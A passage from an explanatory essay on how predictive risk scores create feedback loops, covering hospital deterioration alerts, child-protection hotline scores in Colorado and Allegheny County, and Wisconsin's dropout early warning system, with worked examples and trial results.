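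*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, from January 2026, has a more serious flaw. Of 2,906 patients who triggered alerts, it compared the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the other 1,497. About 15 patients in the first group (1.06%) and 31 in the second (2.07%) had a cardiac arrest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could respond, would fall into the second group. With so few arrests, a few such cases could account for much of the difference.

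### How a successful alert can switch itself off

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of deteriorating without help, so about 200 of them would. The hospital's threshold is 15%, so all 1,000 set off alerts. Staff respond, and only 100 deteriorate.

As with forecasts of readmission, prevention makes the model look wrong: it now seems to overstate the risk twofold. An engineer retrains it on the new records, and it learns to score these patients at 10%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, and the next year 200 patients deteriorate. If the engineer retrains the model every year on the previous year's records, the pattern repeats:

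| Year | Model's score | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | On | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | Off | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | On | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | Off | 200 |

Over time the hospital averages 150 cases a year, but it could have had 100 if it had left the model unchanged. Keeping older records in the training data delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the number of patients is the same each year, the average in the records falls to 15% once they contain as many years with alerts as without, and the alerts stop.

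The result also depends on how often staff respond. If they act on a share a of the alerts, and acting halves a patient's risk, the recorded rate will be

20% × (1 − a ÷ 2)

Nurses at Duke ignored 86% of the NEWS alerts. If staff acted on the other 14%, the recorded rate of deterioration would be 18.6%, and a retrained model would go on sending alerts. The rate falls to the 15% threshold only when staff act on half of them. An alert therefore appears less accurate when staff trust it and use it well than when everyone ignores it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If they usually follow it, a fall in accuracy may mean that the model is helping patients.

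In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining, using records of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted mortality lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) when the threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths. Using one model could also damage the training data for another. A mortality model built after the hospital had begun using a kidney-injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because the kidney alerts had already changed which patients died.

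Adam and colleagues simulated a different feedback loop, in which clinicians sometimes accept a model's wrong answer as the diagnosis. The mistake enters the records as fact, the next version of the model learns from it, and errors build up with each update. The loop is reinforcing because the model's false alarms become confirmed cases in its training data. Sepsis seems especially susceptible because diagnosing it involves judgement, unlike recording whether a patient has died.

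### When a forecast leads to less treatment

An alert normally brings a patient more care, but hospitals can also use forecasts to decide who is too ill to benefit from a scarce treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood when the lungs fail. ECMO is expensive and can cause serious complications, so the hospital in their example decides not to offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival.

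The model learns from records for 2015 to 2020 that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. Doctors therefore don't offer these patients ECMO from 2020 to 2025, and the patients die. Engineers then retrain the model on records from those years, and it estimates their chance of survival at 0%. ECMO might have improved in the meantime, but the hospital wouldn't know, because none of these patients received it.

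The original 9% may itself have been wrong. If it came from nine survivors among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. A little bad luck in the first five years would be enough to exclude the group, and excluding it would then produce data that seemed to justify the decision.

The rule also doesn't account for how much ECMO improves a patient's chance of survival. Suppose 9% of transplant patients survive with ECMO and none without it, while in another group 60% survive with it and 58% without. ECMO would save nine lives per 100 patients in the first group and two in the second, but a rule based on the chance of survival would give it to the second. As Balcarcel and colleagues point out, a high risk of death can mean that treatment is futile for one patient and worthwhile for another.

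Accuracy checks may not reveal the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model can continue to distinguish well between patients who live and patients who die while its use harms some of them. In the following example, a hospital at first treats everyone in two groups of 100 patients. It then starts using a model and withholds the treatment from group A, because the model predicts low survival for that group.

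| Group | Predicted survival | Survivors before | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30 | 10 |
| B | 80% | 80 | 80 |

Twenty more people die, yet a common measure of accuracy improves. The chance that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died rises from 75% to 85%, counting ties as half, because the patients with poor forecasts die more often.

Another check, calibration, would catch the problem in this example. It compares the predicted rate with the observed one, and the model predicted that 30% of group A would survive when only 10% did. But retraining would lower the prediction to 10%, and the check would no longer catch the problem.

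Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for making decisions. If the same share of patients with each set of characteristics dies as before, using the model has changed nothing. A useful alert should therefore cause some loss of calibration, which hospitals tend to treat as a fault to repair. Fewer deaths than predicted suggest benefit and more suggest harm, though a shift toward healthier or sicker patients would have the same effect.

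### What live hospitals have and haven't shown

Hospitals have seen the first half of the self-cancelling loop. SCREEN found that visible alerts led to more tests and fluids, and the CONCERN trial found fewer deaths. In the second half, engineers retrain a model on those improved outcomes and it stops flagging people who need help. This has so far appeared only in simulations and worked examples, not in a published account of a real ward.

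The effect would often be smaller than in the example of the 1,000 patients. If SCREEN's 15% reduction is right, the death rate in the data used to train a model there would fall from about 3.2% to 2.7%. CONCERN's reduction, from 0.95% to 0.55%, is much closer to half. Both reductions are averages over all patients, though, and the effect on those who set off alerts could be larger.

There is also no published case of a hospital repeating the ECMO example, in which a model's forecast leads to a group being denied treatment and retraining then makes the forecast worse. This is only weakly reassuring, because Amusa and colleagues found few papers that described any monitoring after a model's launch, and a family would have no way of knowing that a forecast had influenced a decision to withhold treatment. Many systems use fixed rules, such as NEWS2, that nobody retrains. Retraining therefore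 can't make them stop alerting, but managers may still abandon them because alerts that led to successful treatment look like false alarms.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The remedy that deals most directly with both loops is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary model estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate given whatever care such patients usually get. If alerts change the usual care, they also change the answer. Prediction under intervention instead estimates the risk under a particular treatment, or under none:

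P(deterioration | patient's characteristics, do(treatment))

The word "do" means that the treatment is set by choice, as in an experiment, and not merely observed. The distinction matters because staff treat the sickest patients first. Suppose that half of 1,000 flagged patients are moderately ill and half are severely ill, and that treatment halves the risk for everyone:

| Severity | Treated | Deteriorated | Untreated | Deteriorated |
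|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 60 (15%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 65 (13%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

In the bottom row, the treatment looks almost useless. Overall, 135 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated, so an ordinary retrained model would score them at 13.5%. If the alert threshold were 15%, the alerts would stop.

A method called G-computation avoids this by working out the risk for each level of severity, then averaging over all patients. Without treatment, 10% of the moderately ill and 30% of the severely ill would deteriorate. The groups are the same size, so the average is 20%. The same calculation with treatment gives 10%. The hospital can set its threshold on the 20% figure, which doesn't depend on how many patients staff treat, and use the difference between the two figures to judge how much the treatment helps.

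This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If nurses chose patients partly because they looked grey and sweaty, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be wrong. CONCERN's success suggests nurses notice things that ordinary vital signs don't show. Balcarcel and colleagues would therefore prefer to train such models on randomised trials, but those are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, and medical practice may have changed by the time they finish.

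The method also needs some untreated patients, and there are fewer of them when the alerts work well. If staff treat every severely ill patient, the table's "untreated" column is empty in that row, so the model's estimate of how those patients would fare without treatment isn't based on any such patients. SCREEN's silent alerts provided a comparison for a time. A hospital could maintain one with a hold-out group, but that would mean withholding alerts that may save lives.

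In the ECMO example, by contrast, the missing data is on treated patients. To estimate a transplant patient's chance of survival with ECMO, the model needs data on recent transplant patients who received it. Once a hospital has stopped offering ECMO to transplant patients, it has to get that data elsewhere or start offering ECMO to some of them again.

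## Risk scores at a child-protection hotline

Some American child-protection agencies use software to predict whether a child will be removed from home. Unlike a hospital alert, which predicts something that happens to a patient, this software predicts an outcome that the agencies help to bring about.

Agencies in the United States get about four million calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, and they don't have enough staff to visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe how one of Colorado's largest counties chooses which families to visit. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers go through the new reports. Someone reads out the caller's account, colleagues look up the family's history, and the team agrees on whether to send an investigator. About three quarters of these discussions last less than 15 minutes. The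 teams choose about 30% of reports for investigation, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

The county's software scores each reported child from 1 to 20 on the chance of being removed to foster care within two years. That chance is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model is a logistic regression with several hundred possible inputs, fitted to about 500,000 past records from across the state. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The new allegation isn't an input, so a child with no history can get a low score however serious the allegation is.

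### Predicting the agency's own decision

The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of danger in an agency's files. But removal normally follows only after someone has looked at the family. Suppose two groups of reported children are in equal danger, and the agency investigates one group three times as often:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
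| Children an investigator would remove | 100 | 100 |
| Children investigated | 600 | 200 |
| Children removed | 60 | 20 |
| Removals per reported child | 6% | 2% |
| Removals per investigated child | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on all the reports would rate group A as three times as risky. If the agency used the scores to choose whom to investigate, group A would keep looking riskier, like the listed nationality in the visa example. Engineers can reduce this problem by training the model only on children who were investigated. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as predicting whether a child will be removed from home if the agency investigates.

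That doesn't help if investigators treat similar families differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on those removals would treat that disparity as a difference in risk. Past investigations also affect the model's inputs, since even an investigation that finds nothing adds to the family's history with the agency.

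A score can also directly affect removals. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where some supervisors' case records included a risk score. Access to the score increased foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. If a score predicts placement, an effect like this creates a reinforcing loop.

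The extra placements may still have been right. Later reports of maltreatment fell, although some of that fall could have come from moving children out of the homes that people had been reporting. In Colorado and Allegheny, only the staff who choose which families to investigate see the score, so it can influence removals mainly by changing which families investigators visit.

### The Colorado trial

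Grimon and Mills tested the Colorado tool from November 2020 to March 2022. Their main analysis covers 4,681 children, each counted once, who appeared on 2,832 reports. They randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to teams or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where they could see it, so they consulted it at least that often.

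The researchers measured the results using statewide hospital records, which the agency doesn't write. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report. They also combined the six counts into a "harm index" by converting each into standard deviations from the control group's average and weighting them equally.

| Visits per child | Average without the tool | Estimated change with it | p-value |
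|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Harm index | | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The best-known result is the 21% drop in injury admissions, or about three fewer per 100 children. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 43% to a rise of 2%. None of the six results is statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. All six are in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because one visit can count in several rows.

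The harm index narrowly passes the test. Grimon and Mills had registered its six components before the trial, but not how they would combine them. When they counted each visit only once, the reduction was 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. They also found that the share of children with the most extreme harm scores fell by 60%, from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but they hadn't planned that test. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool helped, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped.

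### Why hospital records are the better measure

The agency's own data would have been less useful, because a repeat report depends on who is watching the family as well as on what happens to the child. Repeat reports fell by about 5%, which could easily be chance. Reports from police fell by 12.5% and reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically clear.

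*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Across 121 counties in eight states, adopting such tools for use during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1% among investigated children. That could mean that fewer of those children were maltreated, that agencies investigated different families, or that investigators became less inclined to confirm an allegation.

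A hospital records a broken arm whether or not the family has a file with the agency. Hospital data still have gaps, because neglect may never lead to a visit and many injuries have innocent causes, but these problems affect both groups in a randomised trial. A more serious problem is that an investigation can change who goes to hospital. An investigator may send a child for a check-up, which is why the count started after 30 days. Frightened parents might also stay away, but total hospital visits hardly changed (down 1%), and the decreases were in the kinds of visit associated with maltreatment.

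### Where the teams' attention went

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the rate was nearly flat across the scores in both groups. The benefit therefore didn't come from teams using the scores to find dangerous homes and investigating more of them. An earlier draft of their paper reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that didn't use the tool, and removed those children from the analysis.

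There are good reasons not to follow the score. State law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids one for others. Within the past year, the agency had also already investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so another visit might have added little. And as in the ECMO example, a high risk doesn't mean acting on it will help much.

With the tool, teams chose different children to investigate at a given score. If teams get better at spotting danger, the children they don't investigate should come to less harm afterwards. Among those children, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the tool (p ≈ 0.07). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The agency recorded the injuries itself, but nobody told investigators the scores, so the scores are unlikely to have made them search some children more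 carefully.

Grimon and Mills analysed discussion notes to find out what the teams had paid attention to. They used software to sort notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested whether they could tell from the topics which teams had seen a score. The discussions had changed only a little. Given one report discussed with the tool and one without, the researchers could use the topics to identify the one discussed with the tool about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

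The share of notes that referred to siblings or custody was about four percentage points higher when the tool was available (p = 0.06). The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", also rose by about four points (p = 0.04). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to ask what had changed. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

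This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect on harm. The notes contain only what someone chose to write down, and the researchers picked the word lists with the tool's design in mind. A team that has just read out a score based on family history may write "prior" more often without thinking any differently.

Transcripts of recorded meetings in Douglas County, another Colorado county, support the idea that staff seldom follow the risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions of 207 reports, some of which included a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said it relied too much on history. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of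 a high score.

A tool that staff use this way is less likely to confirm its own predictions, because a high score doesn't lead to more investigations. Grimon and Mills also found no clear effect on removals, but only about 2% of the children were removed during the trial. The trial had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change, so it can't rule out a feedback loop.

### Low-scoring Black children

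Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the gap was about two points. These figures come from the paper's regression table, but its text puts the first gap at 60 points. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have led teams to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

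The sample included only 170 Black children, under 4% of the total, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The researchers' preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them at the median, gave a smaller reduction that could be due to chance. They found no sign that the children whom teams no longer investigated came to more harm, but with so few children they could have missed an increase.

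Grimon and Mills also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The gaps in investigation rates between Hispanic and other children, and between low-income and other children, would have widened. To estimate the effect on harm, they made an assumption in the software's favor, that no child would have been harmed by going without an investigation the teams had chosen to make. Even then, selecting children by score alone would have done no better at preventing harm than the teams using the tool, unless an investigation helps a child far more than seems realistic.

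### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the first such tool at a hotline in August 2016. The tool applies mainly to reports of neglect, because Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report that meets its legal definition of abuse. It steers staff more firmly than Colorado's tool does. When the score is above 17 and the household has a child aged 16 or under, the software recommends an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

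A software fault let researchers see how staff behave when the score is wrong. Some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's real history, so the tool displayed incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done up to the end of 2017.

Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the rate for reports that belonged in the highest-risk category rose from 58% to 71%. They also used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The agency opened a case for more than half of the underscored reports that staff investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

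They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. In the middle of the range, they investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked for default investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of those families may have been just below the threshold, so not every such investigation was necessarily an error.

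The study measures whether staff agreed with the model's corrected score, not whether they were right about the child. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because the true history was still in the database that staff used every day. Staff would have no such clue if a model were wrong because its training data were skewed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced staff made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did colleagues who had previously worked without the scores. If this difference comes from training and not just from being new, overrides will become rarer as older staff leave.

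### The dispute over race and disability

Critics say that the Allegheny tool turns past surveillance into a risk score. In MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, Richard Wexler of the non-profit National Coalition for Child Protection Reform says of such tools, "All you are doing is programming your biases." *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites earlier research which found that decisions based only on the Allegheny tool's recommendations would have been racially biased, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

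Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the tool, reply that it was designed to be used by staff, so the fair comparison is with how staff decided before they had it. Until August 2016, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. That gap then shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months roughly halved. The biggest change in investigations was among the highest-scoring reports, which the software sends for investigation by default.

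This is only a before-and-after comparison. The timing is consistent with the tool having had an effect, but the overall gap in investigations partly returned in later years, while the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

NCCPR (2019) had already objected to counting a narrower gap as a success if the agency achieved it by "ensnaring more white children". De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures suggest that investigation rates rose slightly for White children and fell slightly for Black children. Whether the rise is a drawback depends on whether those investigations helped.

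Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to check this by counting children whom staff left at home but the agency removed within six months. The share of reports with this outcome fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. But this check again uses removal to measure harm. If staff leave an endangered child at home and nobody reports the family again, their decision counts as correct. Hospital records would be a better test, as they were in Colorado.

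The objection about disability concerns which people appear in government records. Allegheny's original model used data on behavioural health and public welfare, so a parent who got mental-health treatment through a public programme could have a longer file than one who paid a private doctor. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a similar worry about people who had sought government help. They found that staff were no more likely to investigate top-scoring families from poor neighbourhoods than from richer ones. This finding is about how staff used high scores, not which families received them, and the study didn't test for disability. Colorado's developers left race, ethnicity and disability out of the inputs, although a family's history with the agency can still reflect all three.

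The county defends the scores on the grounds that staff could already see the information but had no time to read it all. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* quotes Erin Dalton, director of the county's human services department, who said workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Families can't check the scores because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know them, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. A family whose score was wrong because of the database fault would have had no way to point out the error.

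The tool was still in use in 2026. Allegheny County (2024) listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the other places with such software. It also noted that about two thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk form that staff fill in by hand, so an agency that gives up the software may still score families. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The model predicts removal, and the description leaves out that the agency helps decide that outcome.

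## School dashboards that predict dropout

A school that gets a warning about a pupil can do nothing, so a dropout score may never affect the outcome it predicts. Child-protection staff, by contrast, have to decide what to do about every report, whether or not they see a score.

Early warning systems are common in American schools. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents had one by 2014–15, as Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) note in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Their study covers Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which the state's education department launched in 2012.

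### Red, yellow and green pupils

DEWS estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school within four years. It scored pupils before they reached high school, using over 40 inputs. These included the pupil's attendance, test scores, suspensions, family income, disability and race. They also included data on the pupil's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of classmates who weren't White.

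Scores ran from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 78.5. Each score had a margin of error, usually about three points. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a pupil was high risk if the score plus the margin fell below the threshold, low risk if the score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. With a three-point margin, a score of 70 was red (high risk), 77 was yellow (moderate risk) and 85 was green (low risk).

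The main users were high-school counsellors, who checked the labels of pupils about to enter ninth grade. The department advised them to deal with high-risk pupils first and called the score "a starting point for inquiry", but it didn't require any particular response. A red label might lead to tutoring, counselling or no action. About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year.

### How often the labels were wrong

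Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders from four year groups, the last of which was due to graduate in 2021.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83% | 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |

The scores sorted pupils fairly well. A randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80% of the time. But only a little over 30% of pupils with a red label failed to graduate on time.

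Todd Feathers investigated DEWS for The Markup in April 2023. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reports that the system's predictions were wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. The overall figure fits the table, where about 75% of pupils labelled red or yellow graduated on time. Calling all of those labels wrong is a little harsh, because a red label meant only that a pupil's predicted chance of graduating was below about 75%. Still, a teacher who took "high risk" to mean "will drop out" would have been wrong about most of these pupils.

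The finding on race is harder to reconcile with the study by Perdomo and colleagues. They found that DEWS scores were too pessimistic for all pupils, but especially for White pupils. Among pupils with a true 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

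Both findings can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms. The example below uses Wisconsin's graduation rates for 2019–20, but the flag counts are invented.

| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Flagged | 50 | 400 |
| Flagged, but graduate on time | 35 | 240 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who had a flag | 4% | 32% |

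Here a flag is more likely to be wrong for a White pupil than for a Black pupil, yet among pupils who will graduate, Black pupils are about eight times as likely as White pupils to be flagged. A counsellor deciding how to spend an afternoon needs to know how often flags are wrong, but how often future graduates are flagged matters more to the pupils who have to live with the label.

### Whether a red label helped

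Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the label using regression discontinuity, comparing pupils just on either side of a cut-off. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points. Both differences could be due to chance.

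A five-point gain would be valuable, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The full dataset was large, but only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off for the main comparison. Doubling the width of the band around the cut-off halved the estimate to 2.4 points. The label may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

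They also added the DEWS scores and labels to a new model that forecast graduation from all the other data. If labels changed what happened to pupils, this should have made the forecasts more accurate, but it made almost no difference. This is weak evidence that the labels had no effect, because the test works only if similar pupils got different labels, and that happened only to the extent that the state's models changed from year to year.

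Neither test shows why the effect was so small. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Wisconsin researchers had no data on what schools did after seeing a score. Few schools may have acted on the scores, or the help they gave may not have worked.

### What an ignored flag can still change

A dropout-risk label that doesn't affect graduation rates can't distort the data used to retrain the model, the way a hospital alert can when it saves patients. Schools also record graduation for flagged and unflagged pupils alike, which avoids the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for some cases.

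Even a real five-point benefit would have caused only a modest feedback loop. If help raised a group of pupils' chance of graduating from 65% to 70%, a model retrained on their results would score similar pupils at 70, still low enough for a red label. Only pupils within about five points of the cut-off would lose the label.

The loop would also have been very slow. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, so a year group's results took five years to reach the model. The first scores date from 2013–14 and could have influenced the model for 2018–19. Pupils scored by that model would have entered the training data in 2023–24, but the state withdrew the system in October 2023.

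A faster loop could arise if the labels affect the data used to calculate later scores. If a teacher watches a red-labelled 12-year-old more closely and writes up more misbehaviour, the pupil's next score will be worse. The department also used the previous year's score to calculate a preliminary one each autumn, so a bad score could carry over for a few months until the final data arrived. Nobody has measured whether labels led to more disciplinary records.

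Labels could also lower teachers' expectations. High-school counsellors could see a new student's colour-coded label before meeting them, and García Mathewson (2023) writes in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that educators hadn't been properly trained to understand the labels. Maurice Newton, a Black student, told The Markup that "high risk" was "unmotivating" to struggling students. His classmate Mia Townsend said a counsellor wouldn't recommend her for advanced courses because her grades had slipped. She took two anyway and enjoyed them. Nothing suggests that the counsellor had looked at a DEWS score, but a red label could easily influence a decision like that.

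The graduation estimate makes a net loss of more than about two points unlikely for pupils near the cut-off, which is some reassurance. But tutoring may still have helped some pupils while low expectations held others back. Comparing course placements and disciplinary records on either side of the cut-off would test this more directly.

The department defended DEWS by saying it used the past to predict the future "all in order to change course in the present", as PBS Wisconsin reported in May 2023. That defence depends on the label leading to useful help. The legal case for using race as an input depends on this too, according to Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. She told García Mathewson that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout might justify using race, but not if the system fails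 to prevent it.

In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores from school dashboards. It told districts that it wanted to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff", and did not mention race or false alarms. According to its website, it is still evaluating the future of the system.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything in DEWS plus public data about each district, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class test averages, local incomes and spending per pupil. They then tested each model on about 40,000 pupils who weren't in its training data, using it to pick the 11% at highest risk of dropping out.

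Of the pupils picked using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only school and district data. Just under 70% of DEWS's high-risk pupils graduated, so it did no better than the school and district model. The comparison slightly favours the new models, because they were tested on pupils from the same years as their training data, while DEWS was predicting results for later year groups.

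Perdomo and colleagues argue that the seven-point gap hardly matters for targeting. If help raises anyone's chance of graduating by five points, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 extra graduates. But the gain may not be the same in both groups. If help instead worked for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate, it would produce about 49 extra graduates in the higher-risk group and 40 in the school-only group. Help could also produce more graduates in the school-only group, whose pupils had better attendance and test scores and might be easier to help. No trial has compared the two approaches.

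Targeting schools allows for help that can't go to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes, and avoids giving a 13-year-old a red label. Just five of Wisconsin's 500 or so high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. But this approach overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but weren't in the school-only model's high-risk group. The method works partly because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against assuming it would work in a place like New York City.

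Better targeting may not be the best use of the money. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites theoretical work in which Perdomo found that, when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing recipients more carefully.

### Flags that come with a plan

Some programmes set out what staff should do after a pupil is flagged. In the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, described by the American Institutes for Research (2024), a school assigns staff roles, reviews the data, matches flagged pupils with help and checks whether the help is working. *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) discusses adding such a programme to DEWS.

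In 2017, Faria and colleagues published a randomised trial of the programme in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils across three Midwestern states. Roughly half the schools were assigned to the programme. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no clear improvement in suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the programme also reduced course failure. Absence is the more reliable measure, because teachers decide who fails a course and may have known which pupils were flagged. Schools had considerable trouble implementing the programme, and a year was too short to measure its effect on graduation.

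In a trial that began in 2016, Georgia State University gave 520 new students specially trained advisers, who used risk alerts, regularly reviewed students' degree plans and offered help when it seemed necessary. Another 517 had ordinary advisers. Students with the specially trained advisers had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years and a graduation rate 7% higher after six.

The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the alerts contributed. Only one of the eleven institutions, Georgia State, found significant gains. Even if the programme had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one institution would show a significant gain on any given measure.

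Schechtman and colleagues studied what the advisers added. Over four years, the advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers tested whether each kind of help was related to students' results after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. Five kinds were still related to results. From this, they estimate that two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that advisers had used information about the student that the software didn't have. Advisers' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals.

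Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test doesn't prove the help worked. If an adviser hears that a student has lost a job and suggests financial aid, but the student leaves anyway, that kind of help will still be related to outcomes. The researchers also didn't have the risk scores that the advisers saw, so an adviser who only followed an alert could look like one using private knowledge if the alert drew on data missing from the study.

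### Nevada's funding score

In Nevada, schools get extra money for pupils flagged as "at risk", whether or not staff do anything to help them. The state used to count every low-income pupil as at risk. Its 2023 education budget replaced family income with a score from a private company, Infinite Campus, according to New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024). The company's software estimates whether a pupil will graduate from about 75 inputs, including grades, attendance and how often a parent logs on to the school's website. Pupils with scores in the lowest fifth count as at risk, but schools don't get the extra money for those who already bring in funding for special education or learning English.

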